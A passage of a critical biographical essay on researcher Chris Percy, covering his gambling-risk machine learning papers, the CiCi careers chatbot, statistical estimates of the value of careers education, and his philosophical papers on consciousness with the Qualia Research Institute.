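# Chris Percy: career from education economics to consciousness research

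## Training, consulting work and university posts

Chris Percy is a London consulting researcher who has worked in two largely unrelated fields. The earlier one is the economics of careers education, which examines whether the adviser interviews, employer talks and work experience that schools arrange for pupils improve their later jobs and earnings. The newer one is the study of consciousness, including which systems are conscious and whether a computer could be.

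Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system. Much of the argument about computers depends on computational functionalism, the view that the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for phenomenal consciousness. If that is correct, a machine running the right program would have experiences whatever its hardware.

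For about a decade, Percy has also worked on machine learning for the gambling industry, mostly on how to spot customers at risk of harm and explain why a model flagged them. Percy's biographies mention this third strand of work only by the names of journals and conferences.

### Degrees and posts

Percy studied Chinese Studies at the University of Cambridge and Economics at Birkbeck in London, according to Social Market Foundation's *Chris Percy*, an undated biography on a British think tank's website. The Org's *Chris Percy*, a business directory entry, lists the degrees as an MA from Cambridge and an MSc with Distinction from Birkbeck. Neither source dates the degrees. Cambridge graduates can convert a BA into an MA some years later without further study, so the Chinese Studies degree was probably his undergraduate degree and the first of the two. He later earned a doctorate at the University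 of Derby.

The directory is the only source for Percy's early jobs. It lists Percy as Associate Director at Firetail, a consultancy, and as Senior Consultant at the Telos Institute, with coaching and consulting work on leadership and strategic planning. It also lists Percy as director of CSP Resources, a consultancy, since 2013, the only firm date in this part of the career. ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, also links Percy to CSP Resources. Its *Dr. Chris Percy* gives the job title "Consulting Researcher, CSP Resources" and mentions some 20 years of experience across sectors.

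Percy also served as interim Director of Academic Strategy at King's College London. The ITCILO biography and the University of Warwick's *Honorary appointments* page both include "interim", but the directory omits it. Warwick's version is better to follow, though it has no dates either.

Percy continues to hold two university fellowships alongside the consulting. Warwick lists Percy as an Honorary Research Fellow of its Institute for Employment Research. This is the best-attested post in Percy's career because the listing comes from the university that made the appointment. The evidence for the visiting research fellowship at Derby comes from biographies on other sites, including those of the Social Market Foundation and ITCILO, and from Percy's own profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The profile also lists a visiting affiliation with the Qualia Research Institute,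 an American group that studies consciousness. Titles like "honorary" and "visiting" usually mean an association with a department and no salary.

The Warwick entry's opening description of Percy, a data scientist "working primarily on career trajectories", recurs almost word for word in the Social Market Foundation's biography and in OEB's *Chris Percy*, a conference speaker's note. Percy very likely supplied the text to all three. Nothing suggests that the description is wrong, but the three copies count as only one source.

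The biographies differ in what they list as current work. The Social Market Foundation's biography doesn't mention consciousness. Warwick's includes "the nature of AI", and ITCILO's includes "the metaphysical nature of artificial intelligence", alongside quantum technologies for learning and chatbots for careers support. By the time of the forum profile, Percy was leading a grant-funded project on artificial consciousness, running from April 2025 to April 2026. None of these sources gives a reason for the change.

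### Clients, Parliament and television

Warwick's entry on Percy lists clients including the World Bank, the Open University, the Gatsby Foundation (a charity active in English careers education) and government organisations in eight nations. It also lists publications for the OECD, the ILO and Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training. ITCILO adds local authorities and government departments in all four nations of the United Kingdom, and governments in the Middle East and East Asia. The Social Market Foundation's list includes Rolls Royce and Jaguar Land Rover, and Percy's own includes Cancer Research UK and the Wellcome Trust. Only a few entries give any detail, so it is unclear whether most involved years of work or a single short report. The most detailed entry describes an OECD study across eight countries, which used surveys that follow the same people over time to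 estimate how career interventions affect their later working lives. Percy was the study's lead expert for the UK.

Warwick's entry also lists invited appearances before the House of Commons education committee, without giving dates or subjects, and work as UK country expert for a Europe-wide government network. Percy was an on-screen expert in a three-part Channel 4 documentary about work experience and social mobility, which the Social Market Foundation identifies as "When I Grow Up".

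### Machine learning and gambling harm

Percy's biographies cite the journal *AI Communications*, the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence (ECAI) and workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. His papers there are about gambling. He wrote the earlier ones at BetBuddy, a London company that analysed gamblers' behaviour to detect risk, with its chief executive, Simo Dragicevic, and computer scientists at City University London. UKRI's public grant record for the partnership between the company and the university, *Advancing Consumer Protection Through Machine Learning*, lists two of Percy's 2016 papers among the results.

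The 2016 ECAI paper by Percy, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, *The Need for Knowledge Extraction*, addresses a practical problem with using neural networks to protect online gamblers. A network can learn to flag gamblers who may be in trouble, but the casino, the regulator and the gambler cannot tell from the flag what prompted it. The team's network had more than 500 numerical weights, and reading them would not explain a flag.

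The team used self-exclusion, where a gambler asks the operator to block their account, as a measurable proxy for harm. It is a partial proxy, since people close accounts for other reasons and many who are in trouble never do. The data came from the gambling company IGT and covered 2009 to 2011, with 176 players who had excluded themselves for at least six months and 669 who had not. From records of individual bets, the team computed measures such as "intensity" (bets placed per day) and "variability" (how much the total wagered swings over time). Before training the network, they balanced the two groups with SMOTE, a technique that generates artificial examples of the rarer kind.

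To explain the network, Percy and colleagues used TREPAN, a 1990s algorithm that runs examples through a trained network and grows a decision tree to reproduce its predictions. The tree is a flowchart of questions ending in "leaves", each of which gives a prediction. Each question tests whether at least M of N conditions are true. One in the finished tree tests for at least three of these four: the player is over 31, shows no significant trend in how often they gamble, has a high variability score, and has raised their betting intensity by 49% or more. Percy and colleagues changed how the algorithm chooses questions by subtracting M/N from each candidate's score. This penalises questions that need many conditions to hold at once, which makes the resulting rules easier to read.

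| Model | Accuracy | Leaves | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 79.8% | – | – |
| TREPAN tree | 78.8% | 9 | 5 |
| Tree grown directly from the data, no height limit | 77.3% | 168 | 20 |
| Tree grown directly from the data, height limited to 5 | 75.1% | 25 | 5 |

The TREPAN tree matched the network's predictions in 87.4% of cases, was one percentage point less accurate and had only nine leaves. Trees trained directly on the data were larger and performed slightly worse, which the team took as evidence that training a neural network first was worthwhile. The tree identified most self-excluders by a weak signal on variability or a strong one on intensity. It also split on whether the player lived in Germany, which the team could not explain and said might be a quirk of the sample.

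The result is less impressive than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, a model that always answered "will not self-exclude" would be right for 79% of the original sample (669 of 845 players). The accuracies in the table are test-set averages "post SMOTE". If the test data were rebalanced too, the network's 79.8% is well above the 50% that guessing would achieve, though the team measured it partly on artificial players. If only the training data were rebalanced, the network barely beats a model that always gives the same answer. Second, the team themselves pointed out that a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) had reached 87% on the same data. The readable explanation was therefore about eight points less accurate than the best model available, so Percy and colleagues warned against treating the tree's conclusions as fixed.

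At a responsible-gambling conference in Vancouver in February 2016, the team asked 40 people to choose between a model that was 90% accurate but could not be explained and one that was 75% accurate and fully explained. Seventy percent chose the explained model and 20% chose the more accurate one. The audience had come to hear Percy speak on whether users can understand black-box algorithms, so it probably leaned towards explanation. Treatment providers made a suggestion that seems more useful than the vote, which was to use the opaque model to decide which gamblers to contact and the readable one to work out what to tell them.

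The NeurIPS workshop papers address the same trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Sarkar, Weyde and colleagues (2016) discussed it at the Barcelona meeting in *Accuracy and Interpretability Trade-Offs in Machine Learning Applied to Safer Gambling*. Dragicevic, Percy and colleagues returned to it in 2019 in *Understanding the Risk Profile of Gambling Behaviour through Machine Learning Predictive Modelling*. By then Percy and Dragicevic were at Playtech, a large supplier of gambling software.

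In *Accountability in AI*, published in *AI Communications*, Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues (2021) argued that published ethical principles change little unless companies first build internal audits, which outside accreditation can later check. They tried part of this approach on a Playtech model that predicts problem gambling and found that it was more accurate for women. A "gender-blind" technique then cut the gap between men and women in the true positive rate (the share of at-risk players the model identifies) by 44%, but somewhat reduced overall accuracy. Three of the four authors gave Playtech addresses, so this argument for industry-led accountability came largely from within the industry.

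Percy still works in this field. He co-wrote *The Need for Benchmarks to Advance AI-Enabled Player Risk Detection in Gambling* (Ghaharian, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2025), which lists his affiliation as the International Gaming Institute at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. He is also an editor of the institute's *The State of AI in Gaming 2026* (2026), which includes a survey scoring the maturity of AI work at 83 gambling companies. Governance, which the 2021 article recommended that companies build first, scored lowest of the four dimensions, at 30 out of 100.

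Some of this work appears under the name Christian Percy. *Predicting Online Gambling Self-Exclusion*, by Percy, Franca and colleagues, lists "Christian Percy" with the same personal email address that "Chris Percy" gave in the ECAI paper. The 2021 article prints "Chris Percy" above a Playtech address that begins with "Christian.Percy". These addresses establish that both names in the gambling papers belong to the same person. A note that Percy and Gómez-Emilsson attached to a joint paper on consciousness links this work to the other two fields. It describes Percy's background as artificial intelligence and career transitions, and lists publications in *AI Communications*, ECAI and several consciousness journals.

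Percy's forum profile describes him as "a patent holder in applied ML", and PRISM's *Chris Percy*, the page for a podcast episode on AI consciousness, also mentions a patent in machine learning. Neither gives the patent's number, title or year. The invention may have come out of his gambling work, but that is a guess based on the subject and timing.

### The careers chatbot CiCi

CiCi, a chatbot that answers questions about jobs, courses and qualifications at any hour, combines Percy's machine learning and careers work. The OECD describes it as a single place for young people and adults to find current careers information. It can hand a user over to a human adviser, and a dashboard shows staff what people are searching for.

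The project began in the CareerTech Challenge, a competition that the innovation charity Nesta ran with the Department for Education. FE News reported at the time that Deirdre Hughes, a career guidance specialist, was leading a team to build a tool for advisers who work with adult job seekers. CiCi reached the final, but Challenge Works' *Life-changing job-seeker tools win CareerTech Challenge Prize* lists Bob UK as the winner from 20 finalists and Would You Rather Be as runner-up.

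Percy co-founded CareerChat UK, the company behind the chatbot. An article by Tolond, Hughes and Percy for *Times Higher Education* describes him as a strategy consultant and careers researcher with expertise in quantitative methods, which suggests what he contributed, though no source says who did what. The fullest history is in *Six Years in Careers Chatbots*, a 2026 talk by Hughes and Percy to careers professionals. The first version predated large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The company later added a module that uses one, which many clients keep switched off. Hughes and Percy report more than 25,000 users and 500,000 messages. They also estimate the "extra value" at almost £1 million, but don't show how they calculated it.

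Their evidence that the chatbot helps anyone is still thin, as they more or less concede. In trials of a newer version, mostly with pupils aged 13 to 16, 67% reported learning something new about careers, compared with 38% in an earlier phase, and 59% felt more inspired about their future, compared with 20%. The first phase had 88 respondents and the second had 76, with no comparison group, and feeling inspired just after using a chatbot doesn't show that pupils will choose a better course.

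Hughes and Percy list the lack of proper evaluation among the sector's unmet needs. They planned a randomised trial for 2026–27 with the University of Warwick, funded by a Nuffield Foundation grant. In the trial, 120 students aged 16 to 19 would bring a careers question to one of four sources: a general AI tool such as the free version of ChatGPT, a specialised careers tool, a professional adviser on webchat, or an adviser with access to the specialised tool. A follow-up survey would take place 10 to 12 weeks later. If the students were split evenly, each group would have about 30, which is enough to detect a large difference between a chatbot and an adviser but probably too few to detect a modest one.

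## Statistical studies of what careers education is worth

Percy's main estimates of what careers education is worth come from surveys rather than randomised trials. Researchers compare people who happened to get more of it at school with people who got less. These comparisons can't show on their own that careers education caused the difference in outcomes, which is the main reason people doubt his figures.

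### Recalled contacts with employers

In an early study, Percy and Anthony Mann looked at employer engagement, the contact with employers that a school arranges for its pupils, such as work experience, mentoring or a workplace visit. Mann was director of policy and research at the Education and Employers Taskforce, a charity that works to bring employers into schools. *Employer engagement in British secondary education* (Mann and Percy, 2013) used a February 2011 YouGov survey of 985 people aged 19 to 24, who recalled how many of these activities they had done between the ages of 14 and 19. Only 169 worked full time on a salary and had answered every question the analysis needed.

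Respondents picked their salary from £1,000 bands, so Mann and Percy used interval regression, which works when only the range of each value is known. They controlled for age, gender, ethnicity, region, type of school and highest qualification. Each extra contact was associated with about £900 more a year, or roughly 4.5% of the median salary of £19,500. The top answer in the survey was "four times or more", which they counted as four. Four contacts therefore corresponded to £3,600, or 18%, which is the "up to 18%" in the charity's summary of the study.

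The 18% is therefore a linear estimate for the highest number of contacts, which only 16 people recalled. Mann and Percy also estimated the gap separately for each number of contacts. Compared with people who recalled none, it was £900 for one contact, £2,200 for two, £1,300 for three and £3,900 for four or more. The increase is roughly linear, but the groups are too small to say much about its shape.

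The £900 estimate is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about £100 to £1,700 (standard error £410). The narrower range given in the paper, £500 to £1,300, is a 70% interval. When Mann and Percy modelled percentage differences in pay instead of pounds, the estimate fell to 3.5% per contact and was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.064). They preferred the model in pounds because its estimate was more precise. I don't give that reason much weight, because choosing the less noisy of two models tends to make the result look stronger than it is.

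Mann and Percy say they cannot infer causation from these data. An outgoing teenager might both sign up for more activities and earn more later, and someone whose career is going well may better remember the visit that pointed them towards it. The survey also had no data on parents' jobs or income, apart from what the type of school suggests. But Prue Huddleston of the University of Warwick told them that British schools usually either put a whole class or year group through such activities or didn't offer them, so pupils had little choice. That makes self-selection by pupils less of a concern, though differences between schools could still affect the results.

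Mann and Percy also compared their result with American research. In the best of those studies, researchers randomly assigned 1,764 students either to Career Academies, which combine academic and technical study with work-based learning, or to a control group. Eight years after high school, the Academy group earned 11% more. Those students had years of organised contact with employers, yet the British study linked four brief contacts to a larger gain, which is odd. Mann and Percy suggest that the contacts work by giving pupils trustworthy information they wouldn't get from family and friends, drawing on the sociologist Mark Granovetter's work on the value of casual acquaintances. A simpler explanation for the larger gain is that the British estimate is too high.

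Percy and Mann (2014), in *School-Mediated Employer Engagement and Labour Market Outcomes for Young Adults*, used the same survey and found that people who recalled two or more contacts were less likely to be NEET (not in education, employment or training). Because the respondents are the same, this isn't independent confirmation.

### Careers talks in the 1970 cohort

Percy's next study, *Career education that works* (Kashefpakdel and Percy, 2016), avoided relying on adults' memories of school by using the British Cohort Study, which follows people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. At 16, they reported how many careers talks by outside speakers they had attended in each of the previous two school years, and at 26 they reported their take-home pay. Elnaz Kashefpakdel was a doctoral student at the University of Bath and an analyst at the Taskforce, which funded the work.

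Among 784 full-time workers, each extra careers talk at age 14 to 15 was associated with 0.8% higher pay at 26. The estimate allows for gender, highest qualification, maths results, the mother's social class, a drawing test and television habits at age five, and how many local adults were in the labour market. Kashefpakdel and Percy excluded 42 outliers, and including them raised the figure to 1.1%.

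For someone taking home £25,000 a year, 0.8% is £200, so five extra talks at the same rate would come to about £1,000. The cohort averaged £215 a week, so each talk was associated with about £1.70 more a week in 1996 money. *Careers talks 'boost future earnings', research finds* (Education Business, 2016) gave a higher figure of around £2,000 a year for every six sessions. Six talks come to 4.8%, which is £2,000 only for someone taking home about £42,000 a year, nearly four times the cohort's average.

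Pupils who had one, two or three talks in the year earned about the same as those who had none. The association was clearest among pupils who had five or more, who earned 12.5% more. The 0.8% figure therefore doesn't mean that a school can add one talk and expect its pupils to earn 0.8% more.

The result for the following school year, when pupils were 15 to 16, is harder to explain. Each talk was associated with only 0.1% higher pay, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though the sample was larger, at 1,466. Kashefpakdel and Percy suggest that pupils and teachers were too busy with exams to make use of the talks, which is plausible, but they had no way to test it. The smaller sample for the earlier year also had an unusually high share of graduates, 36% against 11% in the wider cohort, partly because many people couldn't say how many talks they had attended that long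 ago.

This association need not be causal, because schools that invite many speakers may also teach better. Their pupils would then hear more talks and earn more later even if the talks were useless. Kashefpakdel and Percy would have liked to control for differences between schools, but because of a teachers' strike in 1986, school data were available for only about a third of the sample. Their main defence is that a government programme was funding careers activities across many kinds of school at the time, and that pupils had little say in whether they attended. The estimate could also be biased downwards, because controlling for qualifications at 26 hides part of the benefit if talks persuade some pupils to stay in education.

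Experiments avoid most of these problems, and their results are less consistent. IZA World of Labor's *How important is career information and advice?*, an overview by economists, describes the findings so far as mixed. But the experiments mostly test the effects of information about the costs and benefits of education, so they are only indirect evidence about careers talks.

### The return on two guidance interviews

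In 2020, the Careers & Enterprise Company, which supports careers work in English schools, commissioned Percy to estimate the return on investment (ROI) of personal guidance, meaning one-to-one interviews with a trained careers adviser. ROI is the money value of a programme's benefits divided by its cost, and "fiscal" ROI counts only gains to public finances. The government had just announced a spending review, and Percy says in *Personal Guidance in English Secondary Education* (2020) that the aim was to reduce the risk of schools dropping guidance because nobody had quantified its value.

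Percy put the cost at £40 an interview, based on an adviser's day rate of £200, or £80 for two, one by the age of 16 and another by 18. He classed a quarter of pupils as high priority, mainly because they have no job in mind or want one that needs more education than they plan to get. Another 45% have a plan but aren't certain of it. He assumed no benefit for the remaining 30%.

| Source of gain | Share of all pupils | Assumed effect within that share | Return to the public purse per £1 |
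|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer young people NEET | 25% | About 1 in 125 avoids it | £1.00 |
| Higher wages | 25% | Pay rises by 0.8% on average | £2.50 |
| Fewer university drop-outs | 18% | About 1 in 325 stays on | £1.00 |
| Fewer early exits from a first job | 21% | About 1 in 80 stays and earns 10% more | £0.30 |
| Overlap between the first two | – | – | −£0.30 |
| Total | – | – | £4.40 |

The rows add up to £4.50 because of rounding. Higher wages account for more than half of the total, and Percy's calculation for them runs as follows:

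1. Guidance improves pupils' scores on questionnaires about career decisions by 0.25 standard deviations. A 2017 meta-analysis of 57 studies found an average of about 0.35, which Percy lowered because effects are smaller for school pupils and for single sessions.
2. A pupil has to improve by 1.5 standard deviations to go from having no workable plan to having one. Dividing 0.25 by 1.5 gives one sixth, as if one high-priority pupil in six made the switch.
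3. Making the switch raises full-time pay by 5%. One sixth of 5% is about 0.8%. (The match with the 0.8% for careers talks is a coincidence.)
4. Counting full-time earnings up to age 35 and discounting later years, that rise is worth about £2,100 to the pupil. The public purse receives 38% of it, or about £800.
5. Only a quarter of pupils are in this group, so the average gain is £200 for each pupil interviewed, or 2.5 times the £80 cost.

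The 5% in the third step is a cautious estimate, since people in the 1970 cohort who were uncertain or had mismatched plans at 16 earned 11% to 17% less at 34. The weak point is the second step, which Percy calls a "bridging assumption". Trials of guidance measure questionnaire scores soon afterwards, while the cohort studies link teenagers' plans to later pay. No study connects the two, so Percy chose 1.5 standard deviations, which he considered conservative.

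The estimate for NEET uses the same link between better scores and better plans, so about 70% of the £4.40 depends on it. If pupils needed to improve by three standard deviations, the total return would fall to just under £3. If better scores never led to better plans, about £1.30 would remain, and some of that comes from the estimate for first jobs, where Percy rates the evidence as weak. Other inputs can affect the return as much. Doubling the cost, for example, would halve it. But a school can check what it pays an adviser, while nobody has yet measured the link between scores and plans.

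Percy looked for evidence that careers guidance helps pupils who are undecided about their career or whose education plans don't match their ambitions. In a 2018 OECD survey of 15-year-olds in England and Wales, 19.5% of those who had spoken to a school guidance counsellor were uncertain about their career, compared with 25.6% of those who hadn't. About 19% of both groups had mismatched plans. This is some support for a benefit to undecided pupils but almost none for a benefit to mismatched ones, who were by far the larger group in the 1970 cohort.

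He also compared the model with direct evidence. In the 1970 cohort, pupils who had talked to a careers teacher earned 0.14% more, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. This estimate is consistent with the model's average of 0.2% across all pupils, but also with no effect.

To show the uncertainty, Percy ran the model 100,000 times with inputs drawn at random between low and high values. The median return was £3.70, and nearly three quarters of the results were below the headline figure of £4.40. He concluded that the government "should be confident of recouping at least £3" for each £1, but a quarter of the runs returned less than that. He only tested bridges between one and two standard deviations, so the runs can't show what happens if the true figure is outside that range.

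The break-even test in the same report is easier to defend. The interviews pay for themselves if they keep just one pupil in 500 from becoming NEET before the age of 19. A reader can judge whether that is believable without accepting the rest of the model. (For a 7.5% pay rise, the text gives a threshold of one in 250, but that is the figure for society as a whole. For the public purse, the table gives 1.1%, or about one in 90.)

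The consultancy Frontier Economics reviewed the model and found the method appropriate and the calculations correct, but it did not check the underlying research in detail. The Careers & Enterprise Company, which commissioned the work, calls the estimate provisional on its page *Personal guidance in English secondary education* (2020).

### The doctorate and later work on ROI

Percy brought these studies together in a PhD by Published Works at Derby, a degree for which a candidate submits existing publications with a critical appraisal. *Quantifying the economic impact of career guidance in secondary education* (Percy, 2023) covers selected work from 2008 to 2022, a period that overlaps with his first papers on consciousness. Of its three themes, "measuring impact" covers statistical work like the cohort study, "monetising impact" covers the 2020 estimate and a later one for Careers Wales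 that included adults, and "interpreting impact" covers the limits of the evidence and how policymakers should use it. Percy calls his method "linked ROI" because it joins separate findings into a chain where no large evaluation exists. Cedefop, the EU agency, included the Welsh study in a collection that formally sets out the method.

The thesis abstract names two limits that directly affect the headline figures: weak statistical control for causality, and displacement, where one person's gain is another's loss. If an adviser helps a pupil polish a CV and the pupil beats an equally able applicant to a job, the pupil earns more but the country may be no richer. In 2020, Percy had argued that displacement was probably a small part of the return, because a better match between people and jobs benefits everyone, and he made no separate deduction for it. The thesis treats it as a key limitation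 and recommends studying the system as a whole.

Percy and Tristram Hooley, a careers researcher at Derby, then examined how other people calculate ROI. For *Lessons for career guidance from return-on-investment analyses in complex education-related fields* (2023), they searched an academic database and found 3,993 possible papers, none of which gave an ROI for career guidance in schools. They widened the search to adult guidance, school behaviour and schemes to increase participation in education, and took suggestions from 24 experts, which produced 32 studies from nine countries. Only five were about guidance in schools, and one of those was Percy's own.

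The studies differed so much in method and quality that Percy and Hooley warn against simple comparisons of the results. They take the ethical and technical objections to return on investment seriously but argue for keeping the measure, since government analysts will calculate it anyway and academics can at least check their calculations.

In *Investing in careers*, Hooley, Percy and Neary also use return on investment to argue for more spending. They propose an extra £315 million for young people's careers services in England and £235 million for adults'. They estimate a return of £2.50 for each £1 spent on young people, well below the 2020 ratio of 4.4. The Career Development Institute, the professional body for careers advisers, has since repeated the lower ratio in a document on secondary schools, describing it as an average of international studies.

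The OECD presented the cohort study on its education blog, in *Career education that works*, and later published *Career talks with guest speakers*, a policy brief that reviews the evidence on adult employment and gives step-by-step advice on running talks. Mann had by then moved to the OECD as a policy analyst. The eight-country OECD study that Percy worked on uses the same kind of data as the British cohort study. Because it covers several countries, its findings depend less on one generation of British teenagers, but researchers still have to separate the effect of careers activities from that of the schools and pupils involved.

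In England, three Department for Education officials sat on the working group for the 2020 estimate, and the Careers & Enterprise Company wanted it for discussions with the department. Percy and Hooley also list projects on the costs and benefits of guidance in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Policymakers have wanted such figures, but none of these documents links a particular spending decision to them.

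## Philosophical papers on consciousness and the Qualia Research Institute

The journal *Open Philosophy* received Percy's first paper on consciousness on 3 August 2022, before he had finished his doctorate on career guidance. His publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, has nothing earlier on the subject. He continued his careers work afterwards.

Percy's profiles and papers give no reason for his move from education economics to consciousness research. The closest thing to a motive is his remark at a fundraising event about his main co-author, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson: "Andrés has one or two big ideas every month" (QRI, 2025). This shows what Percy values in the collaboration, but not what first drew him to the subject.

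### The Qualia Research Institute

Philosophers use "qualia" to mean the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red or the sting of a burn. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small nonprofit in San Francisco, tries to describe them mathematically. QRI's wiki page, *Qualia Research Institute*, names Gómez-Emilsson and Michael Johnson as the founders in 2018, while EA Forum's *Qualia Research Institute* adds Romeo Stevens. According to QRI's *A Review of 2024 and Plans for 2025*, the institute had two full-time employees in 2024 and relied on donations and volunteers. In 2023, it brought together meditators, physicists and mathematicians to study the effects of ayahuasca in Brazil and of the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT in Canada.

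QRI holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical state rather than the program it runs, and that the brain's electromagnetic field plays a crucial role. It acknowledges that both are minority positions. Two of Percy's joint papers with the institute, discussed below, lean toward these views, so they aren't independent support for them.

Although Percy is only a visiting affiliate of QRI, he was the sole author of both peer-reviewed papers it counted for 2024, one of them still forthcoming, and a co-author of all three it had under review. That year he also presented three pieces of work for QRI at the Tokyo conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, a research society of which he is a full voting member.

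Gómez-Emilsson is the institute's director of research. He has a master's degree in psychology from Stanford and used to work as a data scientist. Another co-author, Alfredo Parra Hinojosa, began collaborating with QRI in 2024 to work on extreme suffering. He runs ClusterFree, which campaigns for the psychedelic DMT as a treatment for cluster headache.

According to the contribution notes in the three papers that Percy and Gómez-Emilsson published in 2022 and 2023, Gómez-Emilsson had the central idea for each and Percy reviewed the literature. Depending on the paper, Percy also collected the objections, worked out the implications or broke the problem into parts.

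### The Slicing Problem

*The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) addresses theories, such as computational functionalism, on which a computer's material doesn't matter to consciousness. It uses a computer made of water as an example.

A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and a dry pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide if both are on, and the water falls into a cup that feeds the output pipe. A single stream shoots past the cup and down a drain. Swapping the drain and the output gives an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one stream is on. The two combine into a NAND gate:

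NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b))

NAND gates are enough to build any logic circuit, so with enough pipes and memory, the water computer could run any program a theorist believes is conscious.

The gates are flat and work the same way at every depth, so a thin sheet can slide in and divide every pipe and gate into front and back halves. Pressing a button inserts the sheet and turns one computer into two, each running the same program on half the water. Food colouring added to one never reaches the other. Pressing the button again removes the sheet and merges them. The puzzle is how many conscious beings exist while the sheet is in.

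If each running copy has its own experience, the button creates a second mind, and further sheets create more, until the channels are too thin for water to flow. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit" because the number of minds grows while the amount of matter stays the same.

A theorist could say instead that identical computations share one experience, so slicing changes nothing. But someone could then alter the back half slightly. If the smallest difference creates a second mind, the exploit works again. If the second mind appears only when the difference passes some threshold, the exploit works at the threshold. If it appears by degrees, the theorist has to explain what a fraction of a conscious being is and which half contributes it. Sharing also has a strange moral consequence. If three people were suffering in slightly different ways, making their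 computations identical would leave one sufferer instead of three, so it might seem right to make the mildest case worse to match the others.

The case against computational theories depends on the intuitions that rich experiences don't appear and disappear so abruptly and that the amount of experience should roughly follow the amount of physical stuff. The best reply is to give up the second intuition. Computational theorists never claimed that experience is conserved like mass, and computations certainly aren't, since the sliced machine performs two where it performed one before. The sheet also cuts every causal connection between front and back, which is a substantial change on any theory in which causal structure matters. This reply raises a problem for people who count minds when they make moral judgements, because pulling out the sheet starts to look like ending a life. Gómez-Emilsson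 and Percy accept that computational theorists can reply this way, and claim only that they owe some answer.

A thought experiment can show people that their theory commits them to something they hadn't noticed, or that two of their beliefs conflict, but it can't show that the unwelcome conclusion is false. The paper notes that an Earth-centred universe once seemed obvious. Building the machine wouldn't help either, because both halves would produce the same output whichever answer was right.

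Gómez-Emilsson and Percy see more promise in theories that identify consciousness with patterns in a physical field. Each half of a sliced field would have less energy than the whole, so the total amount of consciousness need not rise. But a field has no obvious edges, which leads to the problem in their next paper.

### The boundary problem

The binding problem is the question of how the many small pieces of information in a brain become one unified experience. In electromagnetic theories of consciousness, the explanation is that a field is already a single continuous thing. But the field extends beyond the skull, getting weaker with distance and never quite ending, so these theories need to explain why there are separate minds at all.

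The philosopher Gregg Rosenberg set out the boundary problem in 1998. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) argue in *Don't forget the boundary problem!* that researchers have neglected it. Their database search found 92 papers on consciousness that mentioned the binding problem and only five that mentioned the boundary problem, two of which weren't relevant.

Their proposed answer comes from topology, the study of properties that survive stretching, bending and twisting. Field lines can form closed loops, and some closed structures trap electromagnetic energy for a while. Physicists have made knots of light in the laboratory, for example. If brain activity produces such pockets, each would have a definite edge, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that each pocket simply is a first-person perspective. They divide the boundary problem into five parts and answer each one:

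| Question | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Why does experience have a definite edge? | The pocket is closed. |
| Why is our experience not that of a cell or a small brain region? | Smaller pockets may have experiences too, but ours is the one that takes in the output of immediate memory. |
| Why is it not that of a choir or a city? | Larger pockets may also exist, and the answer is the same. |
| Why can't two people share one experience? | Bringing the brain parts close enough to merge would probably destroy the pockets. |
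| Why does experience feel continuous? | Each pocket may last only milliseconds, but memory links it to the ones before. |

Topology appeals to them for two other reasons. Under special relativity, observers in relative motion disagree about which events are simultaneous, which is a problem for a theory in which exact synchrony binds experience, but they would agree about whether a pocket is closed. A pocket could also affect the neurons around it, so evolution could favour it. In *Reflections on The Science of Consciousness Conference 2024* (2024), a post on his blog Qualia Computing, Gómez-Emilsson adds that energy trapped in a pocket resonates in a way that depends on the pocket's whole shape, so a spread-out structure could act as a unit.

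The main objection is that the proposal puts minds almost everywhere. There could be billions of conscious pockets in one brain and more outside it, and Rosenberg had already dismissed an account of this kind as "panpsychism run wild" (panpsychism is the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature). Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that people already accept 30 trillion cells in a human body and 20 quadrillion ants on Earth. That addresses the surprise at the numbers, but Rosenberg also complained that such a permissive theory explains little. The complaint seems fair here, because Gómez-Emilsson and Percy assume that a closed pocket has a perspective and then rely mostly on memory to identify which pocket is ours.

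It is also unclear whether the pockets exist. Experiments suggest that electric fields in the brain influence neurons, but nobody has mapped closed pockets of the kind the theory needs. The authors note that closed loops can't be enough by themselves, because magnetic field lines almost always form them. They also say that their answer works only if fields solve the binding problem. In an informal explainer, *The View From My Topological Pocket*, Gómez-Emilsson (2023) calls topology a "tentative solution".

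The paper proposes a test in which researchers would model the brain's field, look for closed structures, and disrupt them with targeted electromagnetic pulses. If the theory is right, consciousness should briefly collapse, whereas a pulse that misses the boundary should only change what the person is conscious of. However, a pulse strong enough to disrupt the field would probably disturb the neurons as well, so a loss of consciousness wouldn't show which disruption caused it.

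### Pain and pleasure beyond the 0 to 10 scale

The third joint paper is the closest to Percy's economic work, because it is about whether a common measurement can support the ways policymakers use it. Surveys often ask people to rate happiness or pain from 0 to 10, and analysts average the answers as if each point represented an equal increase. Taken literally, a whole-number scale also implies that the worst pain is only ten times as intense as the mildest.

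In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that the true range of valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, is at least a hundredfold, and that people reach the extremes often enough for policy to take them into account. A heavy-tailed distribution has more extreme cases than a bell curve. QRI's earlier *Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* argues for the same idea using a pilot study of people's three best and three worst experiences. The 2023 paper appears to analyse the same survey.

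Gómez-Emilsson ran the survey in 2019 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. It had 97 usable respondents after 13 likely bots were removed. They recalled their most painful and second most painful experiences, scored each on a slider from 0 to 10, and estimated how many times worse the most painful one was than the second. They then did the same for pleasure. The median answer was two for both pain and pleasure.

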